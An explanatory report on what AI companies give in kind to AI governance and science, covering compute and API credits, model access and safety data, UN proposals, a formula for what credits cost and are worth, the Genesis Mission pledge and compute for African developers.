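# What AI companies can contribute in kind to AI governance: compute credits, safety test data and access to models

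## What counts as an in-kind contribution

An in-kind contribution is a gift of goods, services, access or data instead of money. AI companies provide some of the funding for AI governance, the laws, standards, institutions and tests that societies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. They can also give computing time, access to their models, records of how those models behaved in safety tests, and their staff's working hours.

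United Nations bodies, governments and researchers ask for in-kind contributions largely because AI companies hold what they need. Industry developed nearly 90 percent of the most notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, according to *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief by the NYU Center on International Cooperation for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Public bodies have the authority to write rules for those models, but they often lack the computers to run them and the records an outsider would need to judge their safety.

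### Compute, APIs, evaluations and audits

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Some writers, including Bengio, Clare and colleagues in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), also count the software that manages the chips and the data centres that house them. Graphics processing units (GPUs) supply most of this processing power. Engineers designed GPUs for computer graphics, but the chips can carry out many calculations at once, and training a model consists almost entirely of calculations. Most developers rent time on chips over the internet from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS).

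An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules that lets one piece of software communicate with another. AI companies sell access to their models through APIs. A customer's program sends a question over the internet and the model returns an answer, while the model itself stays on the company's computers. Someone with API access can send a model many questions without learning how the company trained it.

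Companies charge for computing time and API requests by the amount used, so they can easily give away a set amount of either. A compute credit is a prepaid allowance for rented computing time, and an API credit is one for requests to a model. Each has a face value in dollars or pounds at the issuer's published prices, and the holder can spend it only with the issuer.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. For example, testers might send a model a thousand requests for help with a crime and count how many it refuses. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system meets a standard, policy or procedure. The organisation's own staff or an independent outsider can carry it out. Evaluation results often serve as evidence in an audit, but an auditor usually also wants to know how the company ran the test, what went wrong after release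 and which safeguards were in place at the time. Answering these questions requires the company's records, whereas an evaluator may need only API access.

### Cash, discounts, lobbying and legal duties

The clearest working definition of an in-kind contribution comes from American election law. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on money in US federal elections. Its *Types of contributions to party committees* covers goods and services that a donor supplies free or below the usual price, unless the seller offers that discount in the ordinary course of business. The definition depends on price, so a gift still counts if the donor hopes to gain from it, as AI companies usually do.

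Cash can pay a researcher's salary or rent GPUs from whichever seller is cheapest, whereas an in-kind gift of AWS cloud computing credits buys services from AWS. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute runs to fund research on keeping AI systems safe and under human control, has attracted both. When the UK government launched the project in July 2025, it announced up to £5 million in AWS credits. The government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI later pledged £5.6 million in funding, and the AI Security Institute put the total then available at £27 million.

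Accountants also treat donated goods and services differently. The United Nations' *UN IPSAS Corporate Guidance*, which applies international public-sector accounting standards to the organisation's books, counts donated equipment above a certain value as revenue, but not donated services. The UN mentions services in a note to the accounts if a single contribution is worth more than $20,000 (in its main accounts) or $5,000 (in those of its other reporting entities), and it treats the loan of a government employee the same way. Cloud credits buy a service, so a UN agency that received a million dollars' worth would probably show no revenue from them. American charities have to disclose more. The Journal of Accountancy's *FASB alters not-for-profit accounting rules for gifts in kind* describes a standard that requires them to give additional information on gifts in kind, including intangible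 assets and some donated services.

In-kind gifts can pose the same risks as cash. The World Health Organization requires the same due diligence and risk assessment for both when they come from companies, according to rules that appear in a document of the ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency).

A commercial discount is harder to tell apart from a gift, because the invoice may look the same. Suppose a university rents computing time with a list price of $100,000 and pays $60,000. The FEC's *Making in-kind contributions to candidates* values a discount at the difference between the usual charge and the amount paid, so by that method the cloud company has given $40,000. But if the company takes 40 percent off for every university that asks, the discount is ordinary business and the gift is zero. A free trial offered to every new customer isn't a gift either. Similarly, the US accounting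 standard for charities quoted in PwC's *Gifts of noncash assets* requires fair value, which has to allow for any discount the charity would have obtained as a paying customer. A credit's face value can therefore overstate the gift even if the recipient uses all of it.

Lobbying can look like a contribution of expertise because it takes skilled people's time and officials may learn a good deal from it. In March, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) gave the UN its views on what the Global Dialogue should discuss. It asked the organisers to stay out of "tangential and highly technical areas such as intellectual property or competition policy", arguing that other forums handle these better. It may be right, but its members also have a great deal at stake in these areas, and CCIA chose the message. A workable test is who sets the task. A company makes an in-kind contribution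 when a ministry asks for an engineer for six months and directs the engineer's work, but it is lobbying if the company decides what the engineer should argue for. An engineer on loan can do some of each.

A disclosure that the law requires is not an in-kind contribution, but anything a company discloses beyond the legal minimum is. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Publishing a framework was a contribution where no law required it. Most such risk management is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law, so a disclosure that counted as a contribution last year may be a legal obligation this year.

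### The kinds of contribution

| What the company gives | Who receives it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and API credits | Academic and non-profit researchers, public institutes, developers in poorer countries | To run experiments, train or adapt models, and test existing ones |
| Access to models, sometimes before release | Government institutes and third-party evaluators (testers that neither built the model nor belong to the company that did) | To check a model's abilities and safeguards independently |
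| Safety audit data: test results, test conditions, incidents and safeguards | Regulators, auditors, researchers, the public | To judge a model's safety, and to compare one model with another |
| Usage data: records of how people use a model in daily life | Researchers and public bodies | To find harms that tests before release miss |
| Language data: text and speech in languages that models handle badly | Local developers and designers of evaluations | To train and test models in those languages |
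| Training courses and seconded staff (employees on loan) | Ministries, regulators, UN bodies | To build the skills that officials need to use and oversee AI |

In-kind contributions often come with cash grants. Credits would be of little use without a salary for the person using them. The Alignment Project awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, and the AI Security Institute can add cloud credits, API credits and help from its own researchers.

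Access to models, unlike credits, raises a problem of secrecy. The company wants to keep its model secret, and the tester wants to keep the questions secret because a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass. OpenMined, a developer of open-source privacy software, worked with the UK institute and the AI company Anthropic to demonstrate an evaluation inside secure enclaves, sealed-off parts of a GPU, which kept each side's material hidden from the other. OpenMined also says that researchers lack the usage data they need to understand the harm AI does in the real world. Evaluations before release cannot supply this data, because they show how a model responds to testers and not what millions of customers will ask.

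Language data and safety audit data are more closely related than the table shows. At a United Nations meeting in 2026, a speaker representing Latin American concerns pointed out that the world has more than 7,000 languages and that AI training and evaluation cover only a fraction of them. Models often behave less safely in the rest, so a good safety score in English is weak evidence that the same model is safe in an Indigenous or Creole language. A health ministry that wants to adopt a tool from abroad may also find that the two countries' audit results use different definitions.

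### Where the request came from

The call for companies to pool such gifts goes back to *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published in September 2024. The body's members were 39 experts from 33 countries who, as IISD notes, served in a personal capacity. The fifth of the report's seven recommendations was a global fund for AI. Public and private donors would contribute money or in-kind help, and the fund would pass it on to countries that could not otherwise obtain it. The in-kind help would include training programmes, staff time, compute, models and curated data sets, all "at lower-than-market cost". The proposal therefore covers discounted as well as free supply, as the election-law definition does.

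Its main reason was the unequal distribution of compute. None of the world's 100 largest high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence acknowledged that this figure is a rough proxy, because most of those clusters lack GPUs and are of limited use for advanced AI. Renting compute is not an easy alternative. The Advisory Body knew of one company in the global South that had spent $70 million renting GPUs for a single three-month training run for a language model, and said that owning them would have cost many times less.

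The proposal was modest compared with these sums. The fund would "put a floor under the AI divide", for example by paying for enough shared compute to train small and medium-sized models that could advise farmers in their own language. It would not guarantee anyone access to the most advanced computing, which even rich countries struggle to buy. The Advisory Body also warned that compute is worth nothing without skilled people and data, which is the best argument for asking companies for several kinds of help at once. It also noted that computing capacity can lie idle or go out of date quickly. A company that lends out idle machines gives up much less than the list price.

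Safety data was a smaller part of the plan. The fund would support tools for testing models, and a separate recommendation asked participants in a new policy dialogue to share serious AI incidents voluntarily. The Advisory Body wanted independent oversight of donations and a board with members from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies. Donors could therefore sit on the board that decides where donations go.

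UN member states took up part of this in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted the same month. They stressed the need for more investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", and asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure, taking into account the Advisory Body's proposed fund. They did not create the fund. The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks the request as completed, but the milestone required only a report on financing options, not any funding.

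Anyone offered help in kind has to work out what the gift is worth and what the giver gets in return. The gift's worth depends less on its face value than on what the recipient would otherwise have paid for and can use. Test records and usage data do not even have a list price to start from. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the United Nations Secretary-General's response to the Compact, states that companies would gain "access to emerging markets and talent pools" in return for charging no more than their costs, or at least less than the market price.

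## How compute credits work and what they are worth

A compute credit's face value is usually higher than both its cost to the company and its worth to the recipient. Most of the gap comes from what happens between the credit's award and its expiry.

### From award to expiry

To get most credits, researchers submit an application that describes a project and estimates how much computing it needs. The company, or a public body that distributes credits for it, then chooses which projects receive them. Anthropic has run a programme like this since May 2025. Its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describes free credits for researchers who use Claude models, and lists 20 foundations, institutions and research groups that have joined as partners.

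The winner opens an account with the issuer and accepts its terms of service. The issuer then adds the credit to the account as a balance. Many cloud companies also ask for a payment card. In a university or a ministry, the paperwork can take weeks because the purchasing and data-protection staff have to approve a new supplier even if the first bill will be zero.

From then on, the issuer meters what the recipient uses and subtracts the published price from the balance. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour (an illustrative price), a $1 million credit buys about 333,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 1,000 GPUs for two weeks or 40 for most of a year. For API credits, the issuer charges by the token, a fragment of text that is on average a little shorter than an English word. If a company charges $5 per million tokens sent to its model and $25 per million tokens in the answers (also illustrative), a test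 of 10,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each way costs $300. A credit that would barely start a training run can therefore pay for months of testing by a small group.

The balance is a sum of money, and the issuer alone sets the prices. The remaining credit buys twice as much computing if the issuer halves the price of a GPU-hour, and less if it raises prices because demand is high.

A credit also works only for services the issuer has declared eligible. Issuers commonly exclude other firms' software and paid technical support, and sometimes the newest chips. Eligible services often include data storage, so the balance can shrink even when no GPU is running.

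A recipient with unspent credits may still be unable to rent a machine. Cloud companies set quotas, which limit how many GPUs one account can rent at a time, and a new account may start with a quota of zero, so the recipient has to request an increase and wait. Even after the company raises the quota, a request can fail because other customers are using every suitable machine in that region. API users face rate limits instead, which cap the number of requests or tokens per minute. Some cloud companies rent out spare machines cheaply on the condition that they can take them back at short notice. A credit buys more computing time this way, but the recipient has to save work regularly so that it can be resumed after an interruption.

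Credits usually expire, often after about a year. That period tends to start when the issuer activates the credit, but a research project may first need several months to hire someone, get the data and write the code. A team that receives a twelve-month credit in January and fills its vacancy in July has six months left to use it. The company keeps any credit that is unspent when it expires.

Once the credit is gone, the company starts to charge the recipient's payment card if it has one on file, and a hundred GPUs left running over a weekend at $3 an hour each would cost more than $14,000. If it has no card, it will normally suspend the account and, after a grace period, delete the stored files. The recipient keeps anything it has downloaded, such as results, code and the weights of an open model (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). But if the recipient has adapted the company's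 own model through the API, the adapted version usually stays on the company's computers and the recipient can use it only by continuing to pay, which is one form of lock-in. Locally owned GPUs would still be available after the grant ended, although somebody would have to pay for electricity and repairs. Testers who worked through an API also can't repeat their tests without a new credit, and by the time they get one the company may have withdrawn the model.

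### Credits and reserved capacity

A credit pays for computing but doesn't guarantee that a machine will be available. With reserved capacity, the company promises that particular machines, or a stated number of a given type, will be available to the recipient between two dates. The company can't rent those machines to anyone else, even if the recipient leaves them idle, so cloud companies normally charge for a reservation whether or not the customer uses it.

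A compute credit may not guarantee that chips are available when a group needs them, and how much this matters depends on the work. A group that tests a model through an API can send its questions overnight, or spread them over a month, and lose little. Training a large model, however, takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs at the same time, with fast connections between them. A team that can get only a tenth of the chips can't always make up for it by training ten times as long. The credit may expire first. A team could therefore have enough credit for the whole run and still be unable to start it.

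A middle option is to give credit holders priority. The company reserves no machines for them but agrees to serve them before some or all of its other customers. It can also serve them last. Credits can have the same face value under either arrangement.

### Cost to the company and value to the recipient

The expected cost of a credit to the company that issues it is:

F × r × [c + q(d − c)]

F is the face value and r is the share of it that the recipient redeems, so F × r is the list-price value of the computing the company supplies. The part in square brackets is the cost of each dollar of that computing.

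If the machine would otherwise have stood idle, the company loses only the extra cost of running it, mostly electricity and cooling. This cost is c, as a fraction of the list price. If the company would otherwise have rented the machine to a customer, it loses what the customer would have paid, which is d, also as a fraction of the list price. The running cost isn't added in this case, because the company would have had to run the machine for the customer too. If q is the chance that the company would have sold the capacity, the average cost is (1 − q) × c + q × d, or c + q(d − c). The price of the chips is not part of c, since the company has already paid it, but a company that bought additional chips to honour its credits would have to include their price.

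The value to the recipient is simpler:

F × r × w

Here w is what the recipient would have paid in cash for computing with a list price of $1. It is nearly always below 1. A laboratory given $1 million in cash might spend a fifth of it on computing and the rest on people, so it would not have paid full price for most of the computing that a $1 million credit provides. The laboratory might also have found a cheaper seller. If a competitor rents out an equally good GPU at half the issuer's list price, a sensible recipient would pay the issuer no more than that, so w can't be above 0.5.

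Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a credit has a face value of $1 million and the recipient redeems 60 percent of it (r = 0.6). Running a machine costs the company 30 percent of the list price (c = 0.3), and a paying customer would have paid 60 percent of the list price after a discount (d = 0.6). There is a 50 percent chance that the company would have sold the capacity (q = 0.5), and the recipient would have paid 40 cents on the dollar for it (w = 0.4). The term in brackets is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The credit therefore costs the company $1 million × 0.6 × 0.45 = $270,000 and is worth $1 million × 0.6 × 0.4 = $240,000 to the recipient. Both amounts are about a quarter of the face value, which is the figure that would appear in a press release.

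The result is sensitive to q:

| Chance that the company would have sold the capacity (q) | Cost to the company | Value to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (machines would have been idle) | $180,000 | $240,000 |
| 0.5 | $270,000 | $240,000 |
| 1 (compute is scarce) | $360,000 | $240,000 |

When the company has idle machines, a credit is a better gift than cash because the company gives up $180,000 and the recipient gains $240,000. When compute is scarce, the company gives up $360,000 to deliver the same $240,000, so giving $240,000 in cash would save it $120,000 and leave the recipient just as well off. Credits and cash are equally good when w = c + q(d − c), which with these numbers happens at q = 1/3. The redemption rate doesn't affect this comparison because it scales cost and value equally.

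A credit costs the company its full face value only if the recipient spends all of it and the company would otherwise have sold all of that computing time at list price (r, q and d all equal to 1). The formula leaves out later gains to the company, such as a recipient who stays on as a customer after the credit runs out.

Holding the other numbers fixed while q changes is a simplification. Scarcity pushes up market prices, so a recipient that needs the computing might have had to pay more for it elsewhere, which raises w. It also makes machines harder to get, which lowers r. If the company serves paying customers first, its q stays close to zero even in a shortage, because credit holders get only the hours that nobody else wanted. Recipients then have to wait, and some of their credits expire. In the example, if a shortage cut redemption from 60 to 20 percent under such a rule, the credit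 would cost the company $60,000 and be worth $80,000 to the recipient.

A reservation puts the cost back on the company, which can no longer sell any of the capacity it sets aside, including what the recipient doesn't use. It does save the running cost of idle machines. The expected cost becomes F × [r × c + q(d − c)]. With compute scarce and the other numbers as before, this is $480,000 instead of $360,000. But the recipient would probably redeem more of the credit. At 90 percent redemption, the credit would cost the company $570,000 and be worth $360,000 to the recipient, or more if the recipient would pay extra for certainty.

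A team runs its most useful experiments first, so w, which is an average, tends to fall as the credit grows. Ten credits of $100,000 to different teams may therefore be worth more in total than one of $1 million. Also, w measures only what the recipient would pay. A test that uncovers a dangerous flaw in a widely used model could be worth far more to the public than a small non-profit could afford, and a poor ministry may have a low w simply because it has no money. The formula is useful for judging how generous a gift is and whether cash would have done more for the recipient, but not whether the research was worth doing.

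### Evidence for the inputs

Real discounts give some idea of d. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists an October 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for US federal agencies. The agreement gives government customers 40 percent off Anthropic's API and two of its other products. For an agency on those terms, d is 0.6, as in the example, and w can be at most 0.6. But this is one agreement with a very large buyer, and other customers may pay different prices. Anthropic also sells scientists a discounted subscription, but d is 1 if the customer who loses out to a credit holder would have paid the full list price. The credit in the example would then cost $600,000 when compute is scarce.

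The evidence on q points to a tight market in 2026. In July, *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a "compute crunch" that had raised the valuations of firms that resell GPU time. Nvidia, which designs most of the GPUs used for AI, had just offered cloud companies large numbers of chips without full payment upfront, in return for a share of the rental revenue. The difficulty was partly that young companies couldn't borrow enough to buy chips, but the arrangement makes sense for Nvidia only if it expects customers to rent the machines. In October, *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (凤凰网, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site also known as Phoenix, said directly that the big cloud companies' computing power was already in short supply and expensive.

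That suggests a q well above one half for recent chips at busy times. Using 1 for everything would be a mistake, because older chips are less in demand and use rises and falls over the day. A company that wanted to keep the cost of its credits down could direct them towards older chips and quieter hours, which would be acceptable for many research projects.

An outsider will find it hard to estimate r, but the issuer can calculate it from its billing system, which records every dollar a recipient spends. A government or foundation that distributes credits could ask for the figure as a condition of taking part. It would be a better measure of a programme than the total awarded.

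The running cost, c, is also private, but it matters less when compute is scarce. As q approaches 1, c disappears from the first formula, and the cost becomes the computing supplied multiplied by the price a customer would have paid. For idle machines, c is the whole cost. A company that makes AI models and rents its chips under a fixed contract might have a very low c, because it pays the same rent whether or not a researcher uses the chips.

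### The Genesis Mission pledge

In October 2026, US technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. President Trump created the programme by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. Its purpose is not AI oversight, but the pledge raises the same questions as any other gift of credits, on a much larger scale.

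In July the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) had already announced more than $800 million in commitments from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies and other partners work with the programme. Those commitments included computing credits and access to models, but also scientific expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. The October total may include some of the same commitments, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

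The October announcement came on the 8th, at a summit in Washington where the administration also launched what the White House (2026), in *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century*, calls its most ambitious science programme. *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the full $2.4 billion to five companies: $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. Those amounts add up to only $2.0 billion. Wilkinson (2026) counted 11 partners in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, so the other six probably contributed the missing $400 million. That would average about $67 million each, which fits with press reports naming only the largest donors.

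The pledges also cover different periods. Anthropic has committed its $150 million over three years, an average of $50 million a year. Nvidia has committed $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year. Nvidia's pledge is nearly seven times as large as Anthropic's in total but only four times as large per year.

Not all of the pledge is clearly computing for scientists. *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's money will support university research, quantum computing and cloud companies that serve government needs, and that Nvidia has not said how it will divide the sum. The $1 billion is Nvidia's own valuation, and without it the pledge is $1.4 billion. If the cloud companies spend their support on Nvidia's chips, some of the money could return to Nvidia, which would make its net cost lower than any version of the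 formula gives.

Nobody has explained how the companies will set the computing aside. Constantin pointed out that "credits are not capacity" and that the donors sell the same machine time at commercial rates. Bloomberg had made the same point in its report on the pledge.

Anthropic's share shows how much the cost depends on the answer. This example assumes that all $150 million is API use counted at list price, that scientists redeem 60 percent of it, and that running costs are 30 percent of list price. None of these are terms of the pledge. It also sets d at 0.6, the fraction of list price that federal agencies pay under the October discount. If scientists get only capacity that no customer wanted, the pledge costs Anthropic $27 million over the three years. If they displace paying customers, it costs $54 million. If Anthropic reserves the full amount in advance and could have sold all of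 it, the pledge costs $72 million. The press release would be the same in all three cases, but a scientist with a deadline might have to wait if only spare capacity were available.

To settle the matter, donors would have to state how many GPUs they will provide and of which type, or how many tokens per minute, and between which dates. They would also have to state who gets priority when demand exceeds supply. It would help to know when unspent credits expire, since a five-year pledge of one-year credits is weaker than one that lets a slow project carry its balance forward.

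The programme is moving quickly. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, from December 2026, reports that the Department of Energy chose the projects from more than 5,000 proposals. Many of them also have public money. Wilkinson describes a $293 million funding round in which large teams had to include a private-sector partner, and in the first 278 team awards companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits. Nvidia is a collaborator on several of the later awards. Some of the donated computing may therefore go to projects in which the donor takes part, which is a possible conflict of interest and a reason to value the donation less highly. The number of projects also doesn't show how much computing scientists have received, because a project can start on public money before using its credits. The Department of Energy could show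 this by publishing the credits that scientists have redeemed, by company and year.

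## Compute and other help for developing countries

Several US technology companies promised poorer countries more than $100 million in computing, training and data through the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Two years later, a group of US technology companies that included them pledged $2.4 billion to American science through the Genesis Mission. The partnership appears to have lapsed after the US administration changed in January 2025, and the State Department seems to have published no account of what was delivered. One of the few later gifts whose size is public, 1.5 million GPU-hours for African developers, seems to have come mainly from an Italian supercomputing centre and not from AI companies.

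### The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI

Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, launched the partnership in New York on 23 September 2024. In a bulletin on the launch, the U.S. Department of State wrote that making AI more inclusive was "not an act of generosity" and served the interests of American firms. The fact sheet, the U.S. Department of State's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024), lists what each company promised:

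| Company | Amount | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $10 million | AWS credits, plus free AI training for two million people worldwide by 2025 |
| Anthropic | Up to $1 million | Access to its Claude models for government projects |
| Google | $10 million for the partnership, out of much larger programmes | Funding for AI training and development projects |
| IBM | Up to $45 million by the end of 2028 | Staff expertise and technology for environmental projects |
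| Meta | More than $10 million over 2024 and 2025 | Grants, training and advertising credits for users of its Llama models |
| Microsoft | More than $12 billion over 2024 and 2025 | Data centres, internet connections and training |
| Nvidia | $10 million a year | Training for developers and IT staff |
| OpenAI | $1 million to begin with | API credits, training and technical guidance |

New compute and API credits therefore came to about $12 million, most of it from Amazon. The fact sheet also mentions more than $60 million in cloud credits that start-ups in emerging economies received in 2024 through an Nvidia programme. But Berry makes clear in *NVIDIA Partners for Globally Inclusive AI in US Government Initiative* that Nvidia's partners provided those credits, and the programme was already running. Berry also puts Nvidia's training at about $10 million but doesn't mention a yearly sum.

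It isn't clear how the State Department reached its total. The pledges add up to $87 million, excluding Microsoft's and counting one year of Nvidia's training. More than half of that is from IBM, which was extending an earlier pledge. Little of Microsoft's $12 billion would count as a contribution in kind, because it is mostly commercial investment in data centres that customers will pay to use.

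Governments and researchers had little time to claim any help. The U.S. Department of State's one-page flyer, *Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI*, gave applicants until 31 January 2025 to express interest, eleven days after Donald Trump took office. The organisations that circulated the call disagreed about what was on offer. YÖK (2025), Turkey's Council of Higher Education, linked the call to $10 million that the State Department planned to spend. Vota (2025), in *Apply Now*, thought the call probably concerned Anthropic's $1 million, and read the terms as requiring a project leader with a government affiliation.

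*Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) describes the partnership's status as unclear and later calls it "inoperational". A copy on the grants directory Granted AI shows that the State Department's page on the partnership is now in an archive that is no longer updated. That alone proves little, because the Department also archived its other pages from those years. The government had also shut down USAID, the agency that ran much of America's digital aid.

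Some companies may have kept their promises anyway, since Amazon, IBM and Nvidia already ran training programmes and didn't need the State Department to continue them. But the fact sheet included no procedure for reporting what recipients received, so an outsider would have to ask each of the eight companies. Announced investments can also be delayed. Okolo cites a press report that Microsoft had not begun building a $1 billion data centre in Kenya that it meant to open in May 2026.

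The new administration prefers to sell American AI rather than give it away. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) sets out a plan to help other countries buy it, with a new World Bank fund and loans from US agencies. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the money would help developing countries "as they import the American AI stack", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*. The Chinese news service 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 export packages, which groups of companies had put together. The closest thing to a gift in the plan is a scheme to send volunteers with technical skills through the Peace Corps, and that help comes from the government rather than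 from companies. Okolo objects that exports alone do nothing about the shortage of trained people, research capacity and working regulators.

### How much compute is missing

The most often quoted figure on African compute comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a guest post for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Using data from 11,000 data scientists who belong to Zindi, an African network for AI talent, Tsado and Lee found that 5 percent had the computing power they needed for research. One percent had GPUs in their own offices and paid only for electricity. The other 4 percent rented GPUs in the cloud, but most could afford only about $1,000 a month, which bought roughly two hours a day on an Nvidia A100, already an old chip by then. Everyone else used an ordinary laptop or Google Colab, a free service that limits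 each person's use. Tsado and Lee estimated that a developer in a rich country could revise a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African counterpart might wait six days.

Zindi's members aren't a random sample of Africa's programmers. The authors also have a stake in the answer, since Lee founded Zindi, and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes investment in African computing. But the basic finding, that most people in the network had no dependable access to a GPU, is easy to believe.

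At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Shikoh Gitau, founder of the technology firm Qhala, estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, rising to 7.5 million within three years. *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), Digital Watch's record of the session, adds that the continent has about 5 percent of the compute it needs.

The need is surprisingly small. About 285 GPUs running continuously would supply 2.5 million hours in a year. India's public computing programme could supply them in three days with the more than 38,000 GPUs it aims to have. Gitau's figure presumably counts projects that could start soon, because nobody knows how much computing Africans would use if it were cheap.

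The 5 percent figure is less plausible, because it would mean that the whole continent gets only 125,000 GPU-hours a year, about what 14 GPUs provide running continuously. Among Zindi's members alone, 440 people were renting GPUs in 2024. If only half of them got their two hours a day, they would have used about 160,000 hours over the year. Gitau's estimate of demand is more useful. She said that having it made it possible to negotiate for a specific amount, 1.5 million hours from Italy and UNDP.

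### The AI Hub for Sustainable Development

Those hours went to the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which the Italian government and UNDP launched in June 2025 with the G7's endorsement. The hub works with 18 African countries. Its six-month programme provides compute and mentoring, and sorts applicants by how soon they could use GPUs. UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) offered 20 places to ventures with a proven market and an immediate need for GPUs, and 100 to earlier-stage ventures. More than 300 applied for the 120 places, according to *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution* (Orwongo, 2026).

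UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 innovators, together with Cineca, a supercomputing centre that belongs to Italian universities and public bodies. That averages about 11,500 hours per innovator, nearly 16 times what a typical paying Zindi member could afford in a year. Italy's ambassador to Kenya also mentioned credits from AWS and Microsoft.

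The companies' share is uncertain. Orwongo credits the 1.5 million hours to Cineca, AWS and Microsoft together, while UNDP names only Cineca in its headline. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi lists the 1.5 million hours as "deployed", along with more than $3 million in "compute cells", probably a slip for "compute credits". If that is the value of what AWS and Microsoft gave, Cineca, the public centre, was the larger donor, since its hours would be worth $4.5 million at $3 a GPU-hour, the illustrative price from the section on credits.

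"Deployed" may also mean only that the hub has assigned the hours. The hub could clarify this by publishing how many hours the ventures used before the programme ended in April. A high rate of use would suggest that mentoring and careful selection can prevent much of the waste in ordinary credit programmes.

### Cloud credits or local GPUs

A donor with money for African computing can buy credits from a cloud company or buy GPUs and install them in Africa. Tsado and Lee compared what $1 million would do each way:

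| | Cloud credits | GPUs installed locally |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups supported | 10 | 15 |
| GPU use per start-up | 5 hours a day | 10 hours a day |
| Duration | 2 years | 5 years or more |
| Total hours (calculated) | 36,500 | about 274,000 |
| Cost per hour (calculated) | about $33 | about $3.65 |

On these figures, local GPUs provide seven and a half times as many hours as credits do. But the credits column doesn't add up, because Tsado and Lee assume that each start-up spends $5,000 a month. Ten start-ups would spend $1.2 million in two years, so $1 million would last only 20 months. The price is also odd. Five hours a day is about 150 hours a month, so $5,000 a month works out to about $33 an hour for an old chip. Elsewhere in the same post, $1,000 a month buys two hours a day, or about $17 an hour.

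One possible explanation is that the $33 pays for a whole server. Cloud companies commonly rent A100s in groups of eight, which would make the price about $4 each. This would also better explain the million-dollar price of the local option. Fifteen start-ups using ten hours a day could share seven machines. A million dollars is plausible for seven servers, with 56 GPUs in total, plus five years of electricity and repairs, but far too much for seven ageing GPUs.

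If Tsado and Lee meant servers in both columns, local hardware provides far more computing time for the money than credits do. If they meant single GPUs, and a start-up could rent one for $3 an hour, $1 million in credits would buy 333,000 hours, more than the local hardware would provide. Either way, the local figure assumes that the start-ups use all their hours. If the machines are idle half the time, each useful hour costs twice as much.

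The comparison also applies better to an aid agency with cash than to a cloud company. Credits often cost the issuer much less than their face value, so a company that gives $1 million in credits might refuse to give $1 million in servers.

Tsado and Lee accept that credits are quicker to arrange and that American cloud companies will readily help to pay for them. But they say African researchers rarely get the newer GPUs and often have to wait until users in the United States finish work for the day. They add that earlier American programmes gave credits to people who didn't use them, and that when a programme did pick strong researchers, the credits ran out within a few months. They also argue that while the machines stay abroad, nobody in Africa learns to install and run a cluster or tests new ways of powering one.

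A donor could fix most of these problems without buying any hardware. A company can promise newer chips and guaranteed hours, give larger credits to fewer teams, or release credits in stages as a team shows that it needs more. Choosing recipients poorly would waste local GPUs as well as credits. The loss of local skills is the one drawback of any credit, however generous, because the company runs the machines.

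Local hardware also carries risks, which Tsado and Lee acknowledge have put donors off. A cluster needs steady electricity, cooling, fast connections and people who can repair it. Nigeria came first in Gitau's ranking of demand for compute but did worse on readiness, partly because of its power supply. Martin Tisné, who founded the public-interest AI organisation Current AI, warned at the same session of "white elephant" data centres standing half-empty because they lack data, models or skilled staff. GPUs also become outdated quickly, so a cluster that arrives two years late has already lost much of its value.

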